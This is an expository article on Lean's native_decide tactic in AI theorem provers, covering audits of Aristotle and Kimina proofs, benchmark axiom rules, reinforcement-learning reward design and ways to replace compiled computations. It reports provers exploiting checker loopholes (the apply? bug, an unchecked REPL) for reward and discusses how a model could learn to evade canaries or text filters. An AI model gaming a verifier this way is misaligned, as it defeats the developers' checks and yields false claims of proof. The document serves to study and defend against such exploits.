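GasStationManager ran the Claude-based tool for replacing native_decide on a few of Kimina's published miniF2F proofs, and all the attempts eventually succeeded. This suggests that at least some of the eleven problems have proofs the kernel can check. But Claude found the replacements, so they can't count towards Kimina's score.

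Errors in the problem statements may matter more than native_decide. Yang and colleagues used an automatic comparison of meaning to estimate that 15.2 percent of the formal statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set did not match the original problems, close to the rate experts had found in a separate project. The eleven Kimina proofs amount to 4.5 percent of the test set. The two percentages measure different things, but a strict axiom check would not remove any of the mismatched statements.

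### Aristotle's olympiad proofs

Harmonic, an AI company, announced in July 2025 that its prover Aristotle had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, posted a link to the Lean proofs, and nine hours later Martin Dvořák pointed out that the proof of Problem 3 and both proofs of Problem 4 depended on Lean.ofReduceBool. Alex Meiburg, who worked on Aristotle, then went through the files and counted sixteen uses of native_decide:

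- The proof of Problem 3 contains one. It checks that the highest power of 2 that divides 8 is the third power.
- The first proof of Problem 4 contains four. One checks that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements, and the other three involve sorting a set of numbers.
- The second proof of Problem 4 contains eleven. Ten find the exponent of a prime in a number, as in Problem 3, and the last uses a factorisation function built on the same operation.

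A person could do the calculation in Problem 3 mentally. In Lean it looks like this:

```
example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by native_decide
```

According to Meiburg, `decide +kernel` fails here because Mathlib defines `padicValNat` through a search that uses well-founded recursion, which the kernel can't reduce. The sorting function has the same problem. Of the sixteen calculations, only the one about {1, 2, 3} works with plain `decide`. Aristotle therefore used compiled code mainly to get around how Mathlib defines certain functions, rather than for speed.

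Kim Morrison reviewed the calls and thought they were correct, but called two "scary". Harmonic's formal version of Problem 4 picks elements from a list by position, with an operation that returns a default value if the position doesn't exist. When compiled code looks up a missing position, it reports an error, called a panic, and continues with the default. The logic assigns the same default, so the answer is still right. Bhavik Mehta suggested that a proof using a library lemma about list positions would avoid both the panic and the axiom.

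Lean users disagreed about whether Aristotle had solved these problems formally. Joseph Myers argued that a proof a person has to review is an informal solution, and that a formal one may depend only on the three standard axioms. He did not object to `native_decide` as a placeholder while someone is working on a proof, provided they remove it by the end. Niels Voss was more lenient. He would treat `Lean.ofReduceBool` like an unfinished proof if someone might be cheating, but would give the AI credit if a person could remove the axiom by substituting `decide` or `decide +kernel`.

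Fifteen of the sixteen calculations on Meiburg's list fail Voss's test, including the one about 8, although all of them are small. A better test is whether someone can find a short proof of the same fact by any method, since the prover has already done the difficult part of the problem. GasStationManager also ran the replacement tool on Aristotle's IMO proofs, and the tool eventually replaced every use of native_decide it attempted.

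These proofs show that a strict count can understate what a prover has achieved. If a judge rejects every proof that depends on compiled evaluation, Aristotle's total falls from five problems to three. If the judge lets someone re-prove facts such as the exponent of 2 in 8 without compiled evaluation, the total returns to five.

Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, defended the tactic as very powerful and said the company was "not too eager to kill its usage". He added that Harmonic could turn it off for any run with little loss of performance. If so, the five solutions probably didn't depend on it. But he gave no figures and did not say that Harmonic had rerun the IMO problems without it.

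Mehta found two unrelated problems with the release. The theorem statements in the solution files did not match those in the separate statement files, and the project's standard build command checked none of the solutions. Dvořák reported that everything built on his computer. Running comparator on the release would have caught a mismatch before publication.

### Kimina, Claude and the search for a false theorem

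Less detail is available about what Kimina computes with native_decide. Mert Ünsal, one of its developers, said that during training the model sometimes learned to enumerate. To show that 69 is the smallest number with some property, for example, it would check that every smaller number fails. Li called the model's reliance on brute force "a headache", because the developers wanted it to solve problems mathematically. Neither linked this enumeration to native_decide, and a prover can also enumerate small cases with decide.

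GasStationManager wrote in December 2025 that Aristotle, Kimina and Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, were all known to produce proofs with native_decide. This statement is the only evidence for Claude and includes no example, so readers can learn little from it about how often Claude uses the tactic or for what. The evidence for Aristotle and Kimina is much better because anyone can inspect their published proofs.

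These audits and discussions contain no public case of a prover using native_decide to prove a false statement, though Harmonic may have seen such cases privately. Achim said the company rarely found correctness problems with the tactic, reported them quickly when it did, and updated Aristotle to avoid them. He thought Harmonic might be among the most frequent reporters of such bugs to the organisation that develops Lean. He didn't describe any of the bugs or say whether Aristotle had exploited one.

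Kimina's public demo produced an apparent case that Li traced to how the demo handled timeouts. Kevin Buzzard had asked the model to prove that the last three digits of 5¹⁰⁰ add up to 13, which is true because they are 625. When Li tried a similar question, the demo marked as valid an answer that surprised Buzzard because it didn't fit with 625. Li first suspected the Lean check, but then found that the demo showed "valid" whenever the check timed out. He said this should not have affected the benchmark results, and Bolton Bailey confirmed that the published miniF2F proofs compile.

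Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe undeserved credit from other sources. Besides the apply? bug, they mention a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Aristotle solved only because the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended. The kernel would accept that proof under any rule about which axioms are allowed.

### What the scoreboards accept

LeanEval, a benchmark run by Lean's developers, has the clearest rule. A problem counts as solved if and only if comparator accepts the solution (LeanEval, *Lean Eval*). Solutions don't have to be readable or follow good Lean style (LeanEval, *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*). The submission service ignores everything except the solver's own proof files (LeanEval, *Submit*), so a solver can't edit the problem or the list of permitted axioms.

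According to LeanEval's security document, every problem permits only the three standard axioms, which rules out native_decide. The document mentions only the old axiom, Lean.ofReduceBool, but the rule works just as well in the versions LeanEval now supports, Lean 4.35.0 and a test version of 4.36.

The same security document listed relying on a single kernel as a weakness, and LeanEval now requires every solution to pass both Lean's own checker and Nanoda.

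LeanEval has also begun to accept software-verification problems. The permitted list has no exception for bv_decide, which Lean users rely on for this kind of work, so solvers cannot use it unless the newer problems have a different list.

Provers have done well under the strict rule. LeanEval ranks Axiom Prover, from Axiom Math, first with 264 problems solved. Some of these involve specific numbers that one might expect a prover to compute, such as the 230 types of crystal symmetry in three dimensions. Comparator accepted the solutions, which don't use compiled evaluation, but the results alone don't show how much harder the rule made them to find.

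ProofBench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, says that a model gets up to 40 turns per problem and receives credit only if the Lean 4 checker accepts its proof. Epoch doesn't mention axioms. Lean accepts a native_decide proof without an error, so Epoch's description leaves open whether ProofBench allows the tactic or excludes it with a separate check. Aristotle is on the leaderboard, but it runs in its own test setup, and Epoch leaves it out of its chart. Because the problems are private, outsiders can't easily audit the solutions as they could with miniF2F.

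Reports of results on PutnamBench, which uses problems from a competition for university students, don't settle the question either. Kimina's developers said the model had solved ten problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 192 attempts was correct, but they didn't mention an axiom rule. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify two DeepSeek solutions on PutnamBench that relied on the apply? bug, but don't say how the benchmark treats native_decide. A PutnamBench score therefore shouldn't be read as strict unless its source says it is.

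Whether a miniF2F proof can use native_decide depends on who ran the test. Li said that Kimina's developers checked proofs with a Lean 4.15 program that runs submitted code and reports the result. He didn't mention an axiom check, and the eleven published proofs show that proofs using compiled evaluation counted. The problems also differ between papers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and say that papers often don't state which one they used. Kimina's version is the one from an earlier DeepSeek prover with five faulty problems corrected.

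| Scoreboard | What counts as solved | Does native_decide count? |
|---|---|---|
| LeanEval | Comparator accepts the proof | No |
| ProofBench | The Lean 4 checker accepts the proof | Not stated in Epoch AI's description |
| PutnamBench | At least one attempt is a correct proof, as Kimina's developers report it | Not stated in their report |
| miniF2F | Depends on the paper | Yes in Kimina's reported score; otherwise depends on the paper |

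Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks forbid native_decide or restrict it carefully, check the output of #print axioms, and use versions of Lean in which known bugs are fixed. Their reasons are the larger trusted base and the known proofs of False. They don't give an example of a benchmark score that native_decide inflated, so the recommendation is a precaution. It is a sensible one for a benchmark whose results are presented as formally verified, because the check takes little effort and someone could exploit the known contradictions.

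They also suggest writing unsolved problems with proof_wanted, a Lean command that states a theorem without letting other proofs use it. This keeps a prover from citing the unproved statement, but it doesn't prevent native_decide, although they say it does. The prover still has to submit an actual theorem, and it can use native_decide there unless the benchmark checks the axioms.

### Inflated scores and announced rules

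Someone who calls a native_decide solution inflated might mean that the theorem could be false. The published evidence gives little support for this in the cases people have examined. Morrison found Aristotle's calculations correct, and GasStationManager's tool found other proofs in the cases it tried. GasStationManager tried only a few of Kimina's proofs, so nobody has publicly confirmed all eleven this way. The risk of a false theorem would be greater in a contest where solvers knew the judge accepted compiled evaluation and had a reason to look for a contradiction.

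The objection could instead be that the model avoided the mathematics by checking cases, as Li complains about brute force. A strict axiom rule doesn't address this, because a model can list every case and have the kernel check them with `decide`, which produces a proof that depends only on the standard axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that `decide` can make a benchmark problem too easy when its formal version is too concrete. If a benchmark is meant to test mathematical insight, its designers need to choose problems that a search can't settle, or restrict particular tactics.

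The complaint is most convincing when it concerns comparisons between provers. If one prover's score includes proofs that use compiled evaluation and another's doesn't, two equally capable provers could differ by four points because of the rules alone. DeepSeek's 438 proofs pass under either rule, while Kimina's total depends on which one applies. Readers who saw only "80.7 percent" could not have known this until someone examined the files.

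A solver who uses native_decide under a rule that allows it has done nothing improper. In the squares example, the tactic gets the right answer by checking every case, and a benchmark can reasonably decide to accept that. But the benchmark has to publish the rule before anyone can rely on it, and it should report what the proofs depend on along with the score. Kimina's developers and Harmonic both published their proofs, so a benchmark can report both figures, for example "197 solved, of which 186 use only the standard axioms".

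## What accepting or rejecting native_decide does to training

A benchmark can report two scores for the same set of proofs, one counting those that use native_decide and one excluding them, but a prover's developers must choose one reward for each proof before the model learns from it. If they reward proofs that use native_decide, the model will use it more often, and if they don't, the model will learn to avoid it, even where the calculation was correct and the rest of the proof was good.

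### The training loop

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Baksys and the rest of the Kimina team describe the loop they used for Kimina-Prover Preview:

1. The software picks 1,000 formal statements from a large collection.
2. The model writes eight candidate proofs for each statement.
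3. Lean checks all 8,000 candidates. A completely correct proof gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0.
4. The software updates the model, and the next round starts with the new version.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a similar loop with 32 candidates per theorem and a negative reward for proofs that fail.

In both loops, the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof. For the squares below 10,000, a native_decide proof and a proof by even and odd cases would each get full reward, because Lean accepts both. Developers who want to treat them differently have to add their own check.

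### A group of eight attempts

Training software often compares the attempts at a problem with each other. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, build on a common method of this kind called GRPO. It gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write something similar again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

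Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the squares theorem. One is a proof that the kernel checks in full, two succeed with native_decide, and five fail. The advantages depend on which successes count:

| Attempt | Number | Every proof Lean accepts counts | Only the kernel-checked proof counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-checked proof | 1 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| native_decide proof | 2 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
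| Failed proof | 5 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

When all three successes count, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of 0.625/0.48, or about 1.29. When only one counts, the mean falls to 1/8 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so that proof's advantage rises to 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65.

Under the lenient rule, training reinforces native_decide twice as much as the kernel-checked proof, simply because the model tried native_decide twice. The strict rule gives the two native_decide proofs the same score as the failures, so training reinforces only the kernel-checked proof.

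The strict rule can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If the two native_decide proofs had been the only successes, the strict rule would have given all eight attempts the same reward of 0, while the lenient rule would have given each of those two proofs +1.73. But on an easy problem where all eight attempts succeed, three of them without native_decide, the lenient rule gives every attempt the same reward and the model learns nothing. The strict rule still gives the three kernel-checked proofs +1.29 and the other five −0.77.

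Kimina's training method subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the original example, each success under the lenient rule would score 0.625 above the mean, and the single success under the strict rule would score 0.875 above it. The team also randomly discarded half of the samples that scored below the mean, because training against too many of them made the model's output lose the required format. Adding a strict rule to this loop would therefore discourage native_decide only about half as much as it would if every sample were kept.

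### Computing where an argument was wanted

Accepting native_decide can teach a model to compute where its developers wanted an argument. In the squares example, checking 10,000 cases earns the same reward as arguing from even and odd numbers, so a model that always computes gets no practice at finding such arguments.

Other features of a training loop can strengthen this habit. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a small prover from scratch with a reward that falls as the proof gets deeper, so the model learns to prefer short proofs. The software also picks a theorem less often once the model has proved it with a single tactic, because no shorter proof is possible. If a loop like this accepted native_decide, one call could earn the highest possible reward, and the software would then rarely pick that theorem again.

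Time limits can have a similar effect. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds, so a correct decide proof that takes the kernel 20 seconds to check would get no credit, while a native_decide proof of the same statement may finish in time.

A strict rule can also make a model less likely to repeat good steps, because GRPO normally applies one advantage to the whole attempt. A long, correct argument gets a negative advantage if it ends with a single native_decide call. Aristotle's proof of Problem 3 at the 2025 olympiad would have counted as a failure, although it used the tactic only to find the power of 2 in 8.

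A developer could limit this damage by adapting Kim and Yun's method, which adds a score for each tactic to the score for the whole proof. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. If the developer counted a native_decide call as an error, only the call and the tactics after it would get the second score.

Developers would have to make this change deliberately, because Lean reports no error when native_decide succeeds. If they added an axiom check only to the whole-proof reward, the call would still get the score for a sound step. Kim and Yun tested the method on general proving ability. It raised one model's miniF2F score from 56.7 to 59.2 percent with 64 attempts per problem.

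### Rewards for false statements

The more serious danger is that a model finds one of the contradictions in compiled evaluation and gets rewarded for using it. Training collections contain many statements that a model translated from ordinary language, and some of the translations are wrong. When Kimina's developers tested their translation model, only 66 percent of its first attempts both compiled and were judged by an AI to have the right meaning. A wrong translation may still be a true statement, but some are false, and a sound checker should never accept a proof of a false statement.

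Suppose one of eight attempts to prove a false statement succeeds because of a faulty compiled function. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. With 32 attempts per problem, a lone success gets +5.57 by the same formula. The method rewards rare successes most strongly, which helps a model learn difficult proofs but also rare exploits. The model could then use the exploit on true theorems as well.

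Kimina's developers reduced this risk by removing statements from the collection when a DeepSeek prover could prove their negation. This filter misses false statements whose negation the prover can't prove, and it can't stop a model from using a contradiction to prove a true statement.

There is no public example of a prover learning to exploit native_decide in this way, but provers have exploited other flaws in proof checking, such as the apply? bug, which let through some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as a sign that trained provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", and recommend the strictest possible verification in the reward.

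NanoProof gives a second example, with a model of only about a billion parameters. Kripner and Straka's prover worked through the Lean REPL, a program that lets software send Lean one tactic at a time. At the time, the REPL didn't have the kernel check the terms that the tactics built. It accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the prover found for problems in miniF2F's validation half. Kripner and Straka print one of them, an invalid proof of a true statement, which Lean rejects when it compiles the file normally.

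A model can exploit a flaw without knowing about it. If it happens to produce a proof that passes, training makes similar proofs more likely. In one respect, native_decide is easier to guard against than these two bugs, because its developers documented it and it leaves an axiom that a checker can look for.

### How developers have treated native_decide

Kimina's developers appear to have accepted native_decide. They describe a reward based on whether Lean compiles the proof, and they mention no rule about axioms. Eleven of their published proofs use the tactic. After training, they had a judge model look for proofs that exploited a badly translated statement. This check can improve the published results, but it can't change what the model already learned from those proofs.

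Less is known about DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. As far as GasStationManager (2025) could tell in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, both used the proof checker's verdict directly as the reward, as Kimina did. That leaves open whether the verdict also depended on which axioms a proof used. The 438 DeepSeek proofs that Yang and colleagues audited don't use native_decide, and Harmonic can turn the tactic off for any Aristotle run, but neither fact shows whether proofs using it earned a reward during training.

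Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) ban native_decide in the proving prompt for *Goedel-Architect*, which directs an existing model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rather than training one. The model first writes a plan of definitions and lemmas, then tries to prove the lemmas separately. The proving prompt also tells the model not to declare axioms and warns that the system will flag extra import lines as violations. When the model submits a proof of the main statement, the system keeps only the proof body and rebuilds it under the original statement. This removes any annotated definitions outside the proof, so the model can't add its own implemented_by override that way.

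A ban in the prompt would be weaker in a training loop. It makes the model less likely to try native_decide, but if proofs that use the tactic still earn reward, every successful violation gets a positive advantage. Over many rounds, the model could learn to ignore the instruction.

Goedel-Architect also uses a text filter while the model is writing the plan. If the file contains native_decide or an axiom declaration, the system returns a "Safeguard rejected" message instead of sending the file to Lean. At this stage, every lemma must have a placeholder instead of a proof, so definitions are almost the only place where the filter could catch compiled evaluation.

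A text filter in a reward could do harm because it would miss other spellings, such as `decide +native`. Suppose the two native_decide proofs in the group of eight used different spellings and the filter caught only one. The proof that got through would receive +1.73 and the other −0.58, although they do the same thing. The model would learn to use the spelling the filter misses.

An axiom check in the reward avoids this problem if it uses an allow-list. Seed-Prover may use such a check. The example proofs in *Seed-Prover* (2025) end with `#print axioms`, so a grading program could read the output and reject any proof that depends on a nonstandard axiom, but the examples don't show whether one does. The check would be particularly useful for Seed-Prover because the system combines lemmas from different attempts, and every theorem that uses a lemma proved by `native_decide` also depends on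 that lemma's axiom.

LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model with 560 billion parameters, has an additional check called "legality detection", which *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) credits with making its proofs more reliable. According to the model card, *LongCat Flash Prover*, the developers added this check, and another that the theorem stays the same, to eliminate reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task. Legality detection could include a ban on native_decide, but the name alone doesn't show whether it does.

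Rechecking a whole proof is stricter than trusting the REPL, but it doesn't necessarily exclude native_decide. Kripner and Straka export every proof that NanoProof finds as an ordinary Lean file and check it again with Lean. This would catch all 12 incorrect proofs, but it would still allow a successful native_decide proof, because Lean accepts those. To exclude them, the recheck also has to check each proof's axioms against a permitted list.

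Developers can also keep native_decide out of the proofs a model learns to imitate. Kripner and Straka first trained NanoProof on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, which doesn't allow native_decide, so this data should contain few or no examples of it. But a model can still discover the tactic later, when it starts to learn from its own successful attempts. Filtering also matters when developers train one model on another's proofs. Kimina's team trained two smaller models on proofs written by the large one, and the smaller models would have learned to imitate any native_decide proofs the team hadn't removed. The team suggests that future work could filter out proofs that rely too heavily on high-level tactics, though it doesn't name native_decide.

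The table summarises these treatments. Its last column assumes that the developers add no other check.

| Treatment | Example | What happens to a successful native_decide proof in training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Kimina-Prover Preview, judging by its reward and published proofs | It gets full reward |
| Ban in the prompt | Goedel-Architect, which doesn't train a model | It becomes rarer but still gets full reward |
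| Text filter | Goedel-Architect's planning stage | It gets no reward unless it uses another spelling |
| Axiom check in the reward | Possibly Seed-Prover | It gets no reward |
| Full rechecking by Lean | NanoProof | It gets full reward |
| Removal from fine-tuning data | NanoProof's Mathlib data, in effect | The model starts with few examples but can still discover the tactic |

### The search for a more robust pipeline

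In May 2025, the apply? bug prompted Lean users to discuss how to make training safer. GasStationManager argued that better checkers would help but not be enough, because a model that explores enough will find any flaw in a checker, and developers who fix one flaw at a time will be in "a constant arms race". GasStationManager proposed that developers instead assume the checker has bugs and design the training so that they find out when a model exploits one.

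GasStationManager suggested putting canaries, statements known to be false, in the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of a canary, the developers know that something is wrong. They could also include both a statement and its negation, and look for cases where the model proves both. Nobody would need to know which of the two is false, so this method would suit collections of machine-translated problems.

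Canaries suit native_decide because they separate its harmless uses from its dangerous ones. A correct calculation can't prove a false statement. If someone changed the squares theorem to claim that every remainder is 0, the program would return false and the tactic would fail, so a model could prove the changed statement only by exploiting an error. A developer who wants to accept native_decide could therefore use canaries to look for contradictions while still rewarding ordinary calculations, but canaries would not reveal whether the model was computing too much.

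Canaries could also miss an exploit. Jason Rute, who had collected contradictions involving native_decide, pointed out that a language model might not try to prove something blatantly false, though it might try a less obviously false statement. GasStationManager suggested that if developers discard each version of a model that proves a canary, they may end up with one that has learned to avoid canaries and still exploits the flaw elsewhere. GasStationManager wasn't sure whether this was realistic.

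The other suggestion was to have a second model read each proof without access to Lean and judge whether the reasoning was valid. Later that month, GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both flagged the problem in DeepSeek's faulty proof, but they also rejected a valid DeepSeek proof whose chained tactics they couldn't work through. Another user, Thomas Zhu, found that o3 had invented some errors in the faulty proof and Opus 4 had missed real ones. These models were too unreliable to decide rewards on their own, although newer ones may do better. o3 was more useful for examining a particular call. When GasStationManager asked it about one of Kimina's native_decide proofs, it explained that the tactic was only counting the elements of a small set.

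Rute was more optimistic about fixing the checker. He thought that if developers relied only on a small amount of heavily inspected code, exploits would become rare and would require something like a true kernel bug. He proposed extending lean4checker to also check axioms and confirm that the theorem's statement had not changed. For training, he wanted a fast checker in the loop and occasional slower, more thorough checks to look for bugs in the fast one. He would require every published result to pass the thorough version.

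GasStationManager agreed that the kernel and the standard axioms might be enough for now. But some people will want a wider trusted base, either to use native_decide or because they need guarantees about programs that actually run, and those guarantees depend on the compiler anyway. After finding the tactic in Kimina's proofs, GasStationManager felt "somewhat conflicted" and thought it might be reasonable to allow it from the start, provided the developers knew about its problems.

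The two positions are compatible, because canaries can run alongside a strict checker. If a developer doesn't need native_decide, Rute's proposal addresses the known problem directly, and canaries can help find flaws that nobody has found yet. Canaries matter more if the developer does need native_decide, because the checker will then accept any contradiction that goes through compiled evaluation.

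### Checking during training or only at the end

Speed is the main argument for a lenient check during training. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, 2025) introduces the Kimina team's own proof-checking server as "a simple verifier for reinforcement learning pipelines" and reports that it checks proofs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as earlier tools. The server keeps imported libraries loaded between proofs and runs many copies of Lean at once.

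The team's figures suggest that there is time for more checks. Its server handled up to 100 checks per second on a machine with 64 processor cores, and training used 640 cores. At the same peak rate per core, checking the 8,000 candidates in a round would take about eight seconds. Actual proofs may well take longer, but the team found that checking wasn't a bottleneck, because the model took longer to write the proofs than Lean took to check them.

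An axiom check should add little to this. It only has to trace which axioms a proof depends on, without running the proof again, and it can skip every candidate that Lean has already rejected. In the example above, that leaves three of the eight proofs to check. Rute expected that even a naive program for checking axioms and statements would be "pretty fast", though nobody in the discussion gave measurements.

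Full rechecking can take much longer if developers recheck all of Mathlib for every proof. The fastest checker in the Lean Kernel Arena takes 63 seconds to check Mathlib, so doing that for each of 8,000 proofs would take 140 hours on one machine. Developers can avoid most of this by checking the library once and then checking only what each new proof adds.

Kripner and Straka solved a similar problem within single proofs. To fix the flaw that NanoProof exploited, the Lean REPL's developers had made the kernel recheck the whole unfinished proof after every tactic, so the total work grew with the square of the proof's length. This also made the REPL reject valid proofs that split into branches, because each branch still contained a gap where the other belonged. Kripner and Straka instead have the kernel check only the terms that the latest tactic adds, so the work grows in proportion to the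 proof's length and branches no longer cause false rejections.

Checking only the final results takes even less work and still keeps native_decide out of a published score. But by then, the model has already learned from proofs that the check rejects. If it has come to rely on native_decide, its strict score will be lower than it could have been, and the developers can correct this only with further training. They may also learn little about exploits from a final check on a benchmark. Most benchmark statements are true, so a proof that exploits a contradiction can look like an ordinary calculation that used compiled code.

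Rute's combination of fast checks in the training loop and thorough ones at intervals makes sense for unknown bugs in Lean, since nobody can write a quick test for a flaw they haven't found. But a fast check can catch native_decide, because its use shows up in a proof's list of axioms. A developer who wants strict proofs should therefore include the axiom check in the reward from the first round, and use a second kernel to recheck only the final results and samples taken during training.

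The reward should check a proof's axioms against an allow-list. If it only searches for the old axiom names, it will start accepting native_decide after an upgrade to Lean 4.29 or later. The reported success rate might then rise, and the developers could mistake this for progress. They can test the reward on a few true statements that the model can prove only by native_decide, since a strict reward should give those proofs no credit.

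## What provers lose without native_decide

A strict reward gives a model no credit for a true statement that it can prove only by native_decide. How much provers lose under a ban therefore depends on how many such statements there are. There seem to be few among the calculations that AI provers are known to make, because a person or another model can usually find a proof that the kernel checks. Provers lose much more when a theorem depends on a computation too large for the kernel.

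### Small calculations and very large ones

Nobody has counted the theorems that a ban on native_decide puts out of reach. Mathlib shows that a great deal of mathematics doesn't need compiled evaluation, but not what is missing, because people who know about the ban may not try to contribute theorems whose proofs would break it.

Mitra (2025), in *Proofs by computation*, listed theorems that mathematicians have proved by reducing them to a large computation, including the four-colour theorem, a result on the chromatic number of the plane, and the value of BB(5), the longest that a five-state Turing machine can run before it halts. Mitra argued that once somebody has reduced a problem to an algorithm, the prover should help run it reliably and efficiently. Kenny Lau, another Lean user, didn't understand why everyone "fixates" on computability when there is much more to mathematics than algorithms.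 Such theorems are a small part of mathematics, but some are famous, and banning native_decide makes them much harder to formalise in Lean.

The calculations in AI-written proofs are usually small. GasStationManager mostly saw small base cases, such as the first few values in an argument by induction. When the kernel can't compute one of these, as with most of Aristotle's calls and the equilibrium results in the trading card study, somebody has to prove the same fact another way. For a certificate of several gigabytes, like those that bv_decide can produce, there may be no other way.

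### Why the kernel gets stuck or slow

The most common obstacle in small calculations is well-founded recursion, which needs a separate proof that the function stops. Mitra's example is a function that finds the first digit of a number:

```
def fstdig (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < 10 then n else fstdig (n / 10)
```

Finding the first digit of 7,654,321 takes six divisions by 10, but decide can't prove that the answer is 7. Lean turns the function that does the repeated division into a recursion over a proof that the function terminates. To get past the first step or so, the kernel has to reduce that proof far enough to expose how it was built. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, explained this in the discussion started by Figueroa-Reid (2025), *opaque recursion definitions break mergeSort decidability*. He said reducing the proof can take a great deal of computation, "exponential even", and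 that the resulting timeouts are hard to debug.

Lean 4.19 therefore made these definitions opaque by default, which stops the kernel from unfolding them. Figueroa-Reid noticed the change when `decide +kernel` could no longer confirm that sorting [1] gives [1]. Breitner also wanted Lean to be able to leave proofs out of the files that other projects import, which it can't do if evaluation depends on them. Mario Carneiro agreed that evaluation shouldn't depend on proofs, but regretted that the change discourages people from using well-founded recursion. He thought Lean should never have implemented such recursion by reducing proofs.

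According to the Lean Language Reference, defining a decision procedure with a tactic such as rw or simp can leave a rewriting step, Eq.rec, inside the procedure, where reduction can get stuck. Programmers can avoid this with the function decidable_of_iff, which converts a procedure for one statement into a procedure for an equivalent one.

Even when reduction works, it can be slow because programmers have chosen data structures that suit compiled code. Lean stores text as UTF-8 bytes, which a processor handles quickly. To compare two short strings, however, the kernel had to encode and decode the text and then compare arrays of bytes. This took at least 86 unfoldings, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0 (2026-05-26)* (2026) release notes. That release gave Lean's simplifier a way to prove whether two strings are equal with less computation. Hash tables also slow reduction,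 on a larger scale.

The kernel is also slow with numbers outside Lean's built-in type of natural numbers, because it represents numbers in a user's own copy of that type in unary, as nested successors of 0. Squaring 9,999 would produce a term with almost 100 million successors.

Compiled code also has limits. Clune (2025), in *Native decide performance on bounded forall problems*, tried to show that every number below 2²⁰ becomes 0 when its binary digits move 20 places to the right. An ordinary loop checked the roughly one million cases very quickly, but native_decide ran out of stack space. The cause was Lean's standard procedure for checking "every n below a bound", which the squares theorem also uses. Lean 4.32 fixed this with a csimp replacement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.0 (2026-07-13)* (2026) release notes. The fix helps native_decide but not decide, because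 the kernel still uses the original definition. However, Clune's statement can be proved without a search, because moving the digits 20 places divides the number by 2²⁰ and rounds down, so any smaller number gives 0.

### Ways to replace a calculation

The squares theorem shows how much a short argument can save. The remainder of n·n on division by 4 depends only on the remainder of n, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The squares of these are 0, 1, 4 and 9, which leave remainders 0, 1, 0 and 1. In Lean, the proof looks like this:

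```
theorem squares_all (n : Nat) : n * n % 4 = 0 ∨ n * n % 4 = 1 := by
  have h : n % 4 = 0 ∨ n % 4 = 1 ∨ n % 4 = 2 ∨ n % 4 = 3 := by omega
  rcases h with h | h | h | h <;> rw [Nat.mul_mod, h] <;> decide
```

The tactic omega, which handles simple arithmetic, proves that there are four possible remainders. For each remainder, the last line substitutes it for n and uses decide to prove what is left, such as the claim that 2·2 leaves remainder 0 or 1. The kernel now checks four cases instead of 10,000, and the theorem holds for every natural number.

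This proof works because the answers repeat every four numbers. When a calculation has no such pattern, there are several other things to try.

The easiest is `decide +kernel`, but it doesn't help with fstdig or with most of Aristotle's calls.

Tactics that calculate by rewriting can avoid the problem of well-founded recursion. Mathlib's norm_num evaluates arithmetic expressions and gives the kernel a proof built from general theorems. The simp tactic can work similarly, using simplification procedures, small programs that each recognise one kind of expression, compute its value and return a proof. Mitra used simp to evaluate fstdig and described this as faster than decide but slower than native_decide, without giving times. Setting simp up to evaluate that one function also took a page of extra definitions.

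Another option is to rewrite the function so that the kernel can compute it. Breitner recommends adding an argument, usually called fuel, that counts down at each step:

```
def fstdigFuel : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,        n => n
  | fuel + 1, n => if n < 10 then n else fstdigFuel fuel (n / 10)

example : fstdigFuel 7 7654321 = 7 := by decide
```

The recursion now follows the fuel, so there is no separate proof of termination to reduce. Someone still has to prove that fstdigFuel agrees with fstdig when there is enough fuel, but only once. Eric Wieser suggested that libraries keep the version that reduces well as the official definition and use csimp to give compiled programs a faster one. Mathlib's contributors would have to make this change for a Mathlib function, and a prover working on an olympiad problem can't wait for them. Breitner also doubted that his general version of the method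 would scale to deep recursions, because the kernel might still have to build a large proof about the fuel.

Finally, a prover can use a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. To show that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, a program could search for a factor by dividing by each odd number in turn, and would need almost 97 million divisions before it found one. Once it has the factors, the kernel needs only one multiplication:

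```
example : 2^67 - 1 = 193707721 * 761838257287 := by decide
```

Any program can search for the factors, because a wrong factor would make the proof fail. This is the best method for large problems with short certificates. It fails for many bv_decide problems because their certificates are too long for the kernel.

### An AI tool that removes native_decide

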